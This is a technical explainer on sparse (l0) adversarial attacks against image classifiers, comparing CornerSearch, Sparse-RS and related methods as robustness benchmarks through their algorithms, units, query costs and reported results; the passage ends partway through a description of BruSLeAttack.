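# Sparse adversarial attacks as robustness benchmarks: CornerSearch, Sparse-RS, SAIF, sigma-zero and sPGD compared

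## What does a sparse attack measure, and in what units?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier err, usually an ordinary image altered in a way that would not change a person's answer. A sparse adversarial attack is a procedure for building adversarial examples by changing only a few pixels, each by any amount.

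Researchers use sparse attacks mainly to measure a model's robustness. They run an attack on a set of test images and report the share that the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack fools the model on fewer images than a strong one, so it makes the same model look more robust. The five attacks that recur in this literature are CornerSearch, Sparse-RS, SAIF, sPGD (short for Sparse-PGD) and σ-zero. Their papers reach different conclusions about which is strongest, partly because they count different things.

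Changes of this kind have physical counterparts. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) mentions broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs, and *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2019) mentions dirt on a windshield. But the match with real threats is loose, so passing a test of this kind does not imply that a model would withstand them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls such mathematically defined tests "highly limited", but defends them because a model that fails them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

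### Scores, budgets and access

For every image the classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Several of the attacks steer by a single number made from these scores, the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest other score:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x)$$

Here x is the image, y its true class and f_j(x) the score of class j. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and less for everything else. The margin is 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5. If an attack changes some pixels and the two scores become 2.0 and 2.9, the margin is 2.0 − 2.9 = −0.9 and the classifier labels the image "dog". A negative margin means the image is misclassified, so an attack can work by lowering the margin below zero.

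An attack needs a limit on how much it can change an image, because otherwise the attacker could replace the image with one of a different class. Sparse attacks set this limit with the l0 norm, the number of non-zero entries in the perturbation (the array of differences between the altered image and the original). *FocusBranch* (2026), a paper on proving robustness to such changes, calls the l0 norm a "pseudonorm". It ignores the size of each change, so halving every change leaves the count the same. Most robustness research instead limits the l-infinity norm (the largest single change), the l2 norm (the Euclidean length of the perturbation) or the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes).

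The pixel budget k is the largest number of pixels an attack may change. The set of pixels a perturbation does change is its support, which a mask records as an array with 1 at each changed pixel and 0 elsewhere. The attack can give those pixels any values the image format allows, and papers usually scale these values so that each colour channel runs from 0 to 1. A pixel whose red, green and blue channels are each 0 or 1 is at one of the eight corners of the colour cube, which include black, white and pure red.

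Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they have. A white-box attack can compute the model's gradients, which show how a small change to each number in the image would affect the margin or another loss. SAIF, sPGD and σ-zero are white-box attacks. CornerSearch and Sparse-RS are black-box attacks, which use only the scores the model returns for the images they submit. (In other papers "black-box" can mean even less access, such as the predicted label alone.) Researchers testing a model normally have full access to it and could use either kind, but they still use black-box attacks, partly because of gradient masking, in which adversarial images exist but the model's gradients are a poor guide to finding them.

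The goal can take two forms, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, treat as separate families. A fixed-budget attack receives k in advance and looks for any misclassification within it. A minimum-norm attack looks for the fewest changes that cause a misclassification:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_0 \quad \text{such that the model misclassifies } x + \delta$$

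with x + δ still a valid image. Sparse-RS, SAIF and sPGD are fixed-budget attacks, while CornerSearch and σ-zero look for the minimum. The difference matters when someone draws a curve of robustness against k. One run of a minimum-norm attack supplies the whole curve, since a perturbation of 11 pixels counts as a success at every budget from 11 upwards. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each k. On the other hand, a fixed-budget attack can spend all its effort on the one budget that the evaluator cares about, and it gains nothing from shaving a working perturbation from 19 pixels to 15.

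Whatever the attack's goal, the usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. A stronger attack leaves a lower robust accuracy. Some papers report the complement, robust error, and others report the attack success rate, whose denominator varies between papers. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack breaks 720 of those, robust accuracy is 18% and robust error is 82%. Croce and Hein compute the success rate over correctly classified images only, which gives 720 out of 900, or 80%. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) assigns a perturbation of size zero to every image that the model already gets wrong, so those 100 images count as successes and the rate is 82%. The two-point gap is harmless here, but for a model with poor accuracy on clean images it can be as large as the differences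 between attacks.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

True robust accuracy at budget k is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack tries some of those perturbations. If one causes an error, the image is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by counting the changed pixels and running the model once. If none does, the image may be robust, or the attack may have missed a perturbation that works. Measured robust accuracy therefore equals true robust accuracy plus the share of all images that are breakable but that the attack failed to break. It is never lower than true robust accuracy, but the attack's result doesn't show how much higher it is.

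So every figure obtained by attack is an upper bound on the true value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, makes the same point and adds that a badly chosen step size or too few iterations is enough to make a model look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defence succeeds only if no attack gets past it. Certified defences give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for a given image, that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) does this with a vote over many copies of the image, each with most of its pixels removed at random.

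An early experiment on adversarial training shows how loose the upper bound can get. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images so that it resists the attack. Each round searches for the perturbation that raises the model's loss most, then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the perturbed image. Croce and Hein trained models against several kinds of perturbation on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and then attacked 500 test images with a budget of 15 pixels out of 784. One model had been trained against l-infinity perturbations, which make many tiny changes spread over the image. Its robust accuracy was 96.0% under SparseFool (an older gradient-based attack), 60.0% under PGD0 (a sparse version of the standard gradient attack) and 0.0% under CornerSearch.

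A weak attack can misrank models as well as overstate their robustness. Of the five models in that comparison, the l-infinity model looked the most robust under SparseFool but proved the least robust under CornerSearch. An attack that is unusually weak against one model can therefore reverse a ranking and lead a developer to choose the least robust model. Comparing attacks on a single model is safer. If both attacks obey the budget and use the same images, the lower robust accuracy is always the better estimate, because an attack cannot push measured accuracy below the model's true robust accuracy.

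Attacks have improved a great deal since 2019, but they still miss images. The current standard, sparse-AutoAttack, is an ensemble of two sPGD variants and Sparse-RS that counts an image as broken if any member breaks it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared a new attack, GRS, with this ensemble on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Over 13 combinations of model and budget, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. On one model trained specifically against sparse attacks, at k = 20, the ensemble left 61.3% of the images correctly classified, GRS left 58.0%, and the two together left 56.3%. The model's true robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 56.3%, but the experiment cannot narrow it further. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) concludes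 more generally that a measured robust accuracy is evidence about the conditions tested and does not establish that all inputs within the limit are safe.

### Why the search is hard

The obvious remedy would be to try everything. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. With one pixel to change and eight corners to choose from there are 8,192 candidates, which a computer can check in moments. With two pixels there are about 33.5 million. With 20 pixels, a common budget for robust models, the number of possible supports is

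$$\binom{1024}{20} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{41}$$

and since each of the 20 pixels can take any of eight corners, the number of candidate images is 8²⁰ times larger, or about 6 × 10⁵⁹. At a billion evaluations a second, the check of a single photograph would take some 2 × 10⁴³ years. Even then it would fall short of a proof, because it would skip all the colours between the corners. Images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs that researchers usually scale to 224 by 224, have 50,176 pixels, and a budget of 50 there allows more than 10¹⁷⁰ supports. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, meet the same explosion from the side of proof: the space of pixels to perturb is, in their words, "discrete and of exponential size".

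Gradient methods handle the l-infinity problem well even though it has infinitely many candidates, partly because its allowed set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed perturbations stays inside the set. The sets defined by l1 and l2 limits are also convex, but the sparse set is not. For example, if one perturbation brightens 20 pixels in the top left of the image and another brightens 20 in the bottom right, each respects a budget of 20 pixels, but their average changes 40 and exceeds it.

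This matters because the standard gradient attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes a step along the gradient and then moves to the nearest allowed point. In a convex set, it can move gradually from one perturbation to a better one. In the sparse set, changing the support requires a jump, in which one pixel returns to its original value and a different pixel is changed instead. The jump can be large, since a pixel may go from black to white, whereas a gradient describes the effect of small changes. Zhong and Liu report that a direct adaptation of PGD to the l0 limit is very likely to get stuck at a perturbation that no small step improves, even though better ones exist. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) points out that non-convexity is also a problem for methods that try to prove robustness, because many of them analyse convex sets.

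Cinà and colleagues note that finding a minimum l0 solution is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows reasonably with the size of the problem. The five attacks use different methods to search a tiny part of the space well.

### Pixels and features

In this literature, "at most 24 changes" can mean 24 pixels or 24 features. A colour pixel has three features, one number per channel, so a CIFAR-10 image with 1,024 pixels has 3,072 features. Zhong and Liu count pixels in *Sparse-PGD*, and a pixel counts as changed if any of its channels changes. Cinà and colleagues count features in their evaluation of σ-zero, so turning a pixel from black to white counts as three changes.

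A budget in pixels has no fixed equivalent in features. Changing 24 features alters at least 8 pixels, if all three channels of each pixel change, and at most 24, if only one channel of each changes. Changing 24 pixels alters between 24 and 72 features. Every perturbation within a budget of 24 features is therefore also within a budget of 24 pixels, and every perturbation within 24 pixels is within 72 features. As a result, a model's true robust accuracy at 24 pixels can be no higher than at 24 features and no lower than at 72 features. Where it falls in that range depends on the model, so it cannot be found by multiplying or dividing a budget by three.

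*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) reports results for its attack with budgets of 24 pixels and 24 features on two CIFAR-10 models, one adversarially trained against l2 perturbations and the other against l1 perturbations. Robust error was 85.7% with 24 pixels and 63.4% with 24 features on the l2-trained model, and 81.0% and 38.3% respectively on the l1-trained model. These figures are lower bounds on the true errors, and the stronger attacks that have appeared since can only raise them, but the effect of the unit is clear enough. Changing only the unit from features to pixels more than doubled the error on the l1-trained model.

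The unit also changes how the two models compare. The l1-trained model leads by 4.7 points when changes are counted in pixels and by 25.1 when they are counted in features. Croce and colleagues expected a difference like this, because a change of 24 features has an l1 norm close to the one used in that model's training, while a change of 24 pixels can have an l1 norm three times as large. Both counts are valid, but they define different tests, which the paper calls "not directly comparable". A σ-zero result at 24 features and an sPGD result at 24 pixels should therefore not be listed in the same column, even when both are reported as k = 24.

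## How does CornerSearch work, and why does it need so many queries?

CornerSearch, which Croce and Hein published in 2019, measures how every one-pixel change to the original image affects the model's output, ranks the changes, and then tests random combinations of the best ones. Most other black-box sparse attacks at the time either enlarged a small set of changed pixels until the model erred, or started from an image that already fooled the model and restored as many pixels as they could. Each evaluation of the model on one image counts as a query, and CornerSearch can use hundreds of thousands of queries on a single small photograph.

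### From one pixel to many

The attack first tries changing one pixel at a time. For each pixel, it makes eight copies of the image, each with that pixel set to a different corner of the colour cube. This gives 8,192 copies for a CIFAR-10 image. A greyscale image needs only two copies per pixel, one with the pixel set to black and one with it set to white. The model scores every copy, and if it misclassifies any of them, the attack stops with a one-pixel perturbation.

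Testing only corners is a shortcut that would miss nothing if the scores varied linearly with a pixel's colour, because a linear function on a cube reaches its extremes at the corners. Neural networks are not linear, so a colour in between is sometimes more damaging, and CornerSearch never tests it.

If no single change is enough, the attack ranks all of them. Each query returns the scores of all classes, so the same 8,192 queries can supply a separate ranking for each class. For every class r other than the original class c, the attack sorts the copies z from highest to lowest by

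$$f_r(z) - f_c(z)$$

CornerSearch makes one further ranking that replaces f_r with the highest score among all the other classes, which amounts to sorting by the margin. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so there are ten rankings. Suppose the model scores a photograph 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and 1.0 for ship. Turning one pixel white might cut dog's deficit from 1.5 to 1.1 and leave ship's unchanged, while turning another pixel black might mostly reduce ship's deficit. With separate rankings, the attack can combine changes that all favour the same class.

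Next come the combinations, starting with k = 2. For each ranking the attack builds a number of candidate images, N_iter, and makes each one by applying k one-pixel changes drawn at random from the top N of that ranking. The probability of drawing the change at rank i is

$$P(Z = i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}, \qquad i = 1, \dots, N$$

With N = 100, the value Croce and Hein used, the first change has a probability of 1.99%, the last has 0.01%, and the top ten together have 19%. Drawing two ranks uniformly at random and keeping the better one gives the same distribution. The average rank is about 34, so a candidate tends to include stronger changes but seldom consists only of the strongest. A ranking may list several colours for the same pixel, so two draws can land on one pixel, and the candidate then changes fewer than k pixels.

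If the model misclassifies any candidate, the attack returns it and stops. Otherwise it raises k by one and tries again, up to a limit, k_max. Because the attack tests small values of k first, its successes tend to use few pixels, which is the aim of a minimum-norm attack. But only the one-pixel stage is exhaustive, and only over corners. From two pixels upwards, the attack draws candidates at random, so it may miss a smaller perturbation than the one it returns.

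### What a single ranking gains and loses

In CornerSearch, no candidate depends on an earlier one, so the model can process the candidates in large parallel batches. Croce and Hein rejected a greedy search, which keeps the best one-pixel change, measures all the one-pixel changes again on the altered image, adds the best of those, and repeats. They objected that it would take too much computation and that a poor early choice would stay in the perturbation and spoil later ones, which cannot happen in CornerSearch.

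The argument that a greedy search would take too many queries depends on the size of the image. On CIFAR-10, a greedy search would need about 8,200 queries for each pixel it added. CornerSearch, with ten rankings and N_iter = 1,000, needs 10,000 for each increase in k, so a single greedy search would use slightly fewer. It would use about eight times as many as CornerSearch only if it ran separately for all ten rankings. On an ImageNet photograph, though, each greedy step would take about 400,000 queries.

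The drawback of independent candidates is that the attack cannot build on a promising one. If a combination of 10 pixels lowers the margin from 1.5 to 0.05, the attack discards it along with the combinations that barely moved the margin, then draws 11 pixels afresh from the same ranking.

The ranking is reliable only to the extent that the effects of different pixels are additive, and in a linear classifier they are exactly additive. Croce and colleagues note in their later paper on Sparse-RS that, for a linear model with binary inputs, an attacker who estimates every weight and then changes the k most damaging inputs has found the best possible perturbation. In a neural network, pixels interact, so two pixels that each lower the margin by 0.4 might lower it by 0.8 together, or by only 0.5 if both disturb the same edge in the picture. Random sampling reduces the problem somewhat, because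 many of the 1,000 candidates will avoid a given redundant pair.

It fails in the opposite case, where changing either of two pixels alone has little effect but changing both has a large one. Such pixels rank low, and the attack builds candidates only from the top N changes. With N = 100, each ranking limits the attack to at most 100 of the image's 1,024 pixels, and fewer if some pixels appear in several colours.

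How much this matters in practice is only partly known. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured interaction on 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models by adding one pixel to a perturbation and dropping another. On every model, the sum of the two separate effects on the margin correlated at 0.95 or higher with the effect of doing both, so pairs of changes are close to additive. But those measurements started from images that a search had already altered, whereas CornerSearch tests changes on the clean image and then applies up to 50 at once. Fifty changes form 1,225 pairs, and small errors in each can accumulate.

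Results at different budgets fit this explanation. Zhong and Liu raised the budget from 10 pixels to 20 on one CIFAR-10 model trained against l-infinity perturbations. Robust accuracy fell from 36.8% to 26.7% under CornerSearch and from 23.2% to 5.3% under sparse-AutoAttack, so CornerSearch gained much less from the extra pixels. The comparison does not isolate the cause, because the attacks in the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble also build on their own partial successes, and CornerSearch does not.

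*GreedyPixel* (2025), a more recent black-box attack, tests changes to one pixel at a time by brute force and keeps those that lower the loss, so it measures each new change on the image with the changes kept so far. It orders the pixels using a priority map from a surrogate, a stand-in model whose gradients the attacker can compute. However, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* points out, the attack computes this order from the clean image and never revises it.

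### The results in 2019

Croce and Hein tested CornerSearch on ordinary models, without adversarial training, using the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They set k_max = 50, N = 100 and N_iter = 1,000. The main results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Mean pixels changed | Median pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CornerSearch | black-box | 99.56% | 2.75 | 2 |
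| Pointwise Attack | black-box | 100% | 4.63 | 3 |
| Carlini-Wagner l0 | white-box | 100% | 16.55 | 11 |
| SparseFool | white-box | 100% | 16.10 | 12 |
| JSMA | white-box | 100% | 54.5 | 47 |

CornerSearch changed a median of two of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, a striking result for an attack that doesn't use gradients. Its advantage over SparseFool is less surprising, because SparseFool minimises the l1 norm and produces sparse perturbations only as a by-product. The nearest competitor was the Pointwise Attack, a black-box method that restores pixels in an image that already fools the model. The two were even closer on MNIST, with medians of 7 and 8 pixels. CornerSearch's random sampling had little effect on the results. In ten repeat runs on CIFAR-10, the median was 2 every time and the success rate varied by about 0.1 percentage points.

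For larger images, the paper used Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with its classes grouped into nine broad ones, and raised k_max to 1,000. The model classified 89 of 100 validation images correctly. CornerSearch fooled it on 83 of those by changing a median of 50 pixels, while SparseFool fooled it on all 89 with a median of 101. CornerSearch's pixel counts exclude its six failures, which lowers its average. Including them would barely change the median, which would move from the 42nd-lowest pixel count to the 45th. CornerSearch took an average of 953 seconds per image, about 55 times as long as SparseFool's 17.

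Results on adversarially trained models were more mixed. With a budget of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, CornerSearch left the lowest robust accuracy on all five models tested, from 2.2% on the ordinary model to 46.0% on one trained against sparse attacks. With 15 pixels on MNIST, PGD0, a gradient attack from the same paper, was stronger on three of five models. CornerSearch was a leading attack in 2019 but not always the strongest, and later attacks have overtaken it.

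The paper also describes a less visible variant, σ-CornerSearch. Arbitrary changes to a few pixels are easy to see, so this version changes only a pixel's intensity and limits the change by how much the colours vary around it. It computes a map of this local variation, the σ-map, from the standard deviation of each colour channel across neighbouring pixels. Areas of uniform colour have a σ of zero, so the attack leaves them unchanged. This σ is unrelated to the attack σ-zero.

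### Counting the queries

The description of the algorithm gives the number of queries for an image that never breaks. With d pixels and K classes it is

$$8d + (k_{\max} - 1) \times K \times N_{\text{iter}}$$

The first term is the number of queries used for ranking. The second is the number used for sampling, which covers all K rankings for every k from 2 to k_max. For CIFAR-10 with the 2019 settings, ranking takes 8,192 queries and sampling takes 49 × 10 × 1,000 = 490,000, for a total of 498,192.

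CornerSearch needs far fewer queries when changing a few pixels is enough to fool the model. If two pixels are enough, the attack stops after at most 18,192 queries. At least half of the successful attacks in the 2019 test on CIFAR-10 stayed within this limit, because the median number of changed pixels was two. If the first success comes at 20 pixels, the total is between 188,192 and 198,192 queries. CornerSearch therefore needs more queries on more robust models, which are the ones researchers most want to evaluate.

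CornerSearch ranks pixel changes by running the model once for every pixel and corner, so on ImageNet the ranking alone takes 8 × 50,176 = 401,408 queries. A white-box attack can estimate the effect of every pixel from one backward pass. If CornerSearch fails on an image, the settings used for Restricted ImageNet allow another 8,991,000 queries (999 values of k × nine classes × 1,000 candidates).

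The full ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so with N_iter = 1,000, each value of k would take a million queries. When Croce and colleagues compared CornerSearch with Sparse-RS on this dataset, they cut N_iter to 200 and put CornerSearch's total at about 600,000 queries per image. Even then, they ran it on only 100 images, compared with 500 for most other attacks. The other black-box attacks in the comparison had a limit of 10,000 queries, and CornerSearch's ranking step alone uses about 40 times that many.

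Their total counts the sampling for only one value of k, which is correct for an attack at a fixed budget. They use the same method to get "more than 17,000" queries on CIFAR-10, where the full search over k can take nearly 500,000. The two figures are for different uses of the attack, so anyone comparing query counts has to state which one they mean.

Lower settings can reduce the number of queries used for sampling but not the number used for ranking, which grows in proportion to the number of pixels. Zhong and Liu ran CornerSearch on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images because it requires so much computation, and left it out of their experiments on larger images.

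## How does Sparse-RS search without gradients?

Sparse-RS keeps the best perturbation found so far and tests a random change to it with each query. Unlike CornerSearch, it has no ranking stage, so its first query already tests a complete perturbation of k pixels.

RS stands for random search, an optimisation method that dates from the 1960s. It proposes a random change to the current solution and keeps the change only if the result is better. Croce and colleagues argue that random search suits sparse attacks because it can handle any constraint as long as it can draw candidates that satisfy it. Jumps between supports are difficult for gradient methods, but random search can make them as easily as any other change. Four of the five researchers had already used random search in Square Attack (2020), which works under l-infinity and l2 limits.

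### Swapping pixels

The attack first chooses k pixels at random and sets each to a random corner of the colour cube. It then runs the model on this image and records the margin as the loss.

In each iteration the attack picks a few of the k changed pixels at random and restores their original colours. It then picks the same number of unchanged pixels and sets each of those to a random corner. If M is the current support, A the set of pixels it drops and B the set it adds, the new support is

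$$M' = (M \setminus A) \cup B, \qquad |A| = |B| = \alpha k$$

where α is the fraction of the support that changes. If the loss of the new image is lower than the lowest so far, the new perturbation replaces the old one. Otherwise the attack discards it. The search ends when the loss falls below zero, which means the model has misclassified the image, or when the queries run out. The usual limit is 10,000.

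Suppose a cat photograph has a margin of 1.5 and the attack has a budget of three pixels. The attack turns one random pixel white, one red and one black, which lowers the margin to 1.1. It then restores the red pixel to its original color and turns a new pixel blue. This lowers the margin to 0.7, so the attack accepts the swap. Next it restores the white pixel and turns another one green. This raises the margin to 0.9, so the attack rejects the swap and keeps the white, black and blue pixels.

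The green pixel might still have been useful. Suppose it lowers the margin by 0.2, while the white pixel it replaced lowered it by 0.4 and the black one by only 0.1. Replacing black with green would have helped. But the attack keeps no record of rejected pixels, so it can try that swap only if it happens to draw the same pixel in the same colour again.

Sparse-RS always changes exactly k pixels and uses only corner colours, on the assumption that larger changes cause a misclassification sooner. Like CornerSearch, it therefore misses any perturbation that needs an intermediate colour. Pixels that stay in the support keep their colours, so a pixel in a useful position but with the wrong colour has to leave the support and return later. When the budget counts features instead of pixels, the attack treats the image as a greyscale one with three times as many pixels and otherwise works the same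 way.

The acceptance test compares scores from different queries, so it needs consistent scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) exploits this with a defence that multiplies the scores in each reply by a random factor. The predicted class stays the same, but a candidate with a margin of 0.9 can now look better than one with a margin of 0.7. Anyone testing their own model can avoid the problem by reading the scores before they are scaled.

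### How many pixels to swap

The fraction α shrinks during the run, much as gradient methods reduce their step size. Large swaps explore widely early on, and small ones later refine a perturbation that is already good. A single setting, α_init, determines the whole schedule. The table shows the resulting swap sizes for a budget of 20 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, rounded to whole pixels with a minimum of one.

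| Iterations | α | Pixels swapped, α_init = 0.3 | Pixels swapped, α_init = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | α_init / 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 50–199 | α_init / 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 200–499 | α_init / 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 500–999 | α_init / 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000–1,999 | α_init / 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 2,000–3,999 | α_init / 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 4,000–9,999 | α_init / 12, falling to α_init / 20 | 1 | 1 |

The schedule stretches or shrinks in proportion to the query limit. A run limited to 1,000 queries moves on to small swaps much sooner than a run limited to 10,000, so it differs from the first 1,000 queries of the longer run.

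Croce and colleagues compared the schedule with constant values of α on an ordinary ImageNet model. Small constant values still fooled the model on most images but raised the median number of queries, especially for large k. Large constant values fooled it on clearly fewer images. The schedule's starting value, α_init, mattered less. The success rate stayed close to 100% for starting values between 0.01 and 1, dropping slightly at the top of that range, and values from 0.1 to 0.4 used the fewest queries. They used 0.3 in their main tests.

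Zhong and Liu later used α_init = 0.8 in their evaluations, which include many adversarially trained models, and report that their tuned version outperforms the original. Both choices can be reasonable, because a setting that is fast on a fragile model may not be the strongest on a robust one. With α_init = 0.3 and k = 20, the attack swaps single pixels from iteration 200 onwards. It then has difficulty replacing two pixels that work only as a pair, because dropping either one alone raises the loss. With 0.8, it can still swap two pixels at once until iteration 4,000. The best value also varies by task. Croce and colleagues used 0.1 for some attacks on images and 1.6 against a malware detector.

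Zhong and Liu also changed the loss, so α may not account for all of the improvement. They replaced the margin with the cross-entropy of the true class y on the altered image z, which the attack tries to raise:

$$-f_y(z) + \log \sum_r e^{f_r(z)} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{r \neq y} e^{f_r(z) - f_y(z)}\Big)$$

The margin depends only on the closest competing class, whereas the cross-entropy depends on all of them. Suppose the scores are 4.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and 1.0 for ship, and a swap raises ship to 2.5 without affecting the others. The margin is still 1.5, so the original attack rejects the swap. The cross-entropy rises, so the tuned attack accepts it, which leaves both dog and ship within 1.6 of cat.

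Even with good settings, a run tests only a small part of the possible swaps. A support of 20 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image allows 20 × 1,004 × 8 = 160,640 single-pixel swaps, 16 times the usual query limit. A run may therefore stop improving while helpful swaps remain untested.

### The expected number of queries

Croce and colleagues analysed the search for a linear model with binary inputs, where each of the d inputs allows one change and each change has a fixed effect on the score. Their Proposition 4.1 gives the expected number of queries that Sparse-RS needs, swapping one input at a time, to fill its support with k of the m most damaging changes:

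$$\mathbb{E}[t_k] = k(d-k) \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{j\,(m-k+j)}$$

Here j is the number of weaker changes still in the support. A swap lowers j by one if it drops one of those j changes, which has probability j/k, and draws one of the m − k + j top-m changes still outside, which has probability (m − k + j)/(d − k). The expected wait for such a swap is one divided by the product of these probabilities, and the sum adds these waits from j = k down to j = 1. The count never rises, because the attack rejects any swap that replaces a top-m change with a weaker one and so raises the loss. When m is larger than k, the total is less than k(d − k)(ln k + 2)/(m − k).

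For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 1,024 and k = 20, the factor in front of the sum is 1,004 × 20 = 20,080. If any of the best 100 pixels is good enough, the search needs about 10 queries to find the first and about 248 to find the last, because by then only one of the 20 pixels in the support is worth dropping. The total is about 850 queries, or about 390 if any of the best 200 pixels is good enough.

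An attacker could instead measure each pixel separately. On a linear model, this takes about 1,024 queries and identifies the best 20 pixels exactly, while random search would need about 32,000. Random search takes fewer queries only when good pixels are enough, and in this example the two methods need the same number at m = 86. The advantage of random search is much greater on large images. For an ImageNet photograph with 50,176 pixels and k = 50, the formula gives about 2,300 queries to find 50 pixels from the best tenth, while measuring every pixel would take about 50,000.

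These numbers come from a simpler problem than the real one. Each input in the linear model allows one change, but a colour pixel has eight corners. If only one of the eight made a pixel useful, each helpful swap would be an eighth as likely and the 850 queries would become about 6,800. Pixels also interact in a neural network, so the list of the best 100 shifts as the support changes. Croce and colleagues justify the linear model by noting that most modern networks are piecewise linear and therefore behave linearly close to a given image. But turning a pixel from black to white is a large change that can easily move the image outside the region where this holds.

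The proposition also doesn't specify how good the pixels have to be. Changing 20 of the best 200 may be enough to fool a fragile model, but a robust model might require something close to the best 20. Even by the linear formula, finding those would take well over the usual 10,000 queries.

### Results in 2022

The main experiment used VGG-16-BN and ResNet-50, two ImageNet models trained without adversarial training. The attacks could change up to 50 pixels, about 0.1% of the image, and produced the following robust errors.

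| Attack | Access | Budget of computation | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | black-box | 10,000 queries | 98.2% | 95.8% |
| PGD0 | white-box | 2,000 iterations | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| CornerSearch | black-box | 600,000 queries | 82.0% | 72.0% |
| PGD0 with estimated gradients | black-box | 10,000 queries | 61.4% | 51.8% |

CornerSearch's figures come from only 100 images, so they are uncertain by roughly eight points either way, but the gap to Sparse-RS is larger than that on both models. Randomness in the Sparse-RS search had little effect on its success rate, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points on VGG and 0.7 on ResNet over ten runs with 50 pixels.

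Most images needed far fewer than 10,000 queries. With 50 pixels on VGG, the median was 88 and the mean 737, counting each failure as 10,000. With 150 pixels, the attack broke every image that VGG had classified correctly, with a median of 25 queries and a mean of 171. Half of these images were therefore broken in the first stage of the schedule, when the attack was still replacing more than 20 pixels at a time and had not begun any fine search. This reflects the fragility of ordinary models as much as the strength of the attack.

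Croce and colleagues concluded that the untargeted version of Sparse-RS, which accepts any wrong class, outperformed all black-box and even all white-box attacks on the models they tested. They made this comparison in 2022, before sPGD and σ-zero existed. The lead was narrower when the budget was counted in features. With 50 features, Sparse-RS reached success rates of 92.8% on VGG and 88.8% on ResNet, against 89.6% and 87.2% for PDPGD, a gradient-based attack. The difference on ResNet is eight images out of 500. In targeted attacks, which have to produce one particular wrong class, PDPGD was ahead on ResNet by 94.2% to 80.0% with a budget of 150 features.

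Adversarially trained models are harder to attack. On the two CIFAR-10 models from the comparison of pixels and features, with a budget of 24 pixels, Sparse-RS clearly outperformed the other two attacks. It reached robust errors of 85.7% and 81.0%, compared with 68.7% and 72.7% for PGD0 and 59.3% and 64.9% for CornerSearch. All the attacks had computational budgets the same as or similar to those on ImageNet, so PGD0 did not stop after only a few steps.

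Black-box attacks proved especially useful on ABS and Binary ABS, two models for MNIST digits that had appeared unusually robust. To classify an image, each runs 50 steps of gradient descent through a generative model from each of 1,000 starting points. Computing gradients through this whole procedure is possible in principle but takes too much computation, so earlier tests had relied on black-box attacks. With at most 12 pixels changed, the Pointwise Attack had found robust errors of 31% for ABS and 23% for Binary ABS, and CornerSearch found 29% and 28%. Sparse-RS reached 55% and 51% with the same total of 50,000 queries as CornerSearch, split into five runs from different random starts. The test covered only 100 images, but gaps of more than 20 points are too large to put down to the small sample, so these models had looked robust largely because the earlier attacks were weak.

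Sparse-RS also has a patch version, which changes only a small square that the attack can move, and a frame version, which changes only the image's border.

### BruSLeAttack and GreedyPixel

BruSLeAttack (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2024) keeps the swapping and the acceptance rule but chooses pixels less randomly. Before the search, it draws one random image in which every colour channel is 0 or 1. Any pixel the attack changes takes its colour from that image, so each position has one possible colour instead of eight and the attack only has to search over positions. It estimates each pixel's influence from how often changes involving that pixel raised the loss, relative to how often the pixel was in the support. It keeps influential pixels more often and replaces the others. When it adds pixels, it favours positions where the random colour differs strongly from the original.

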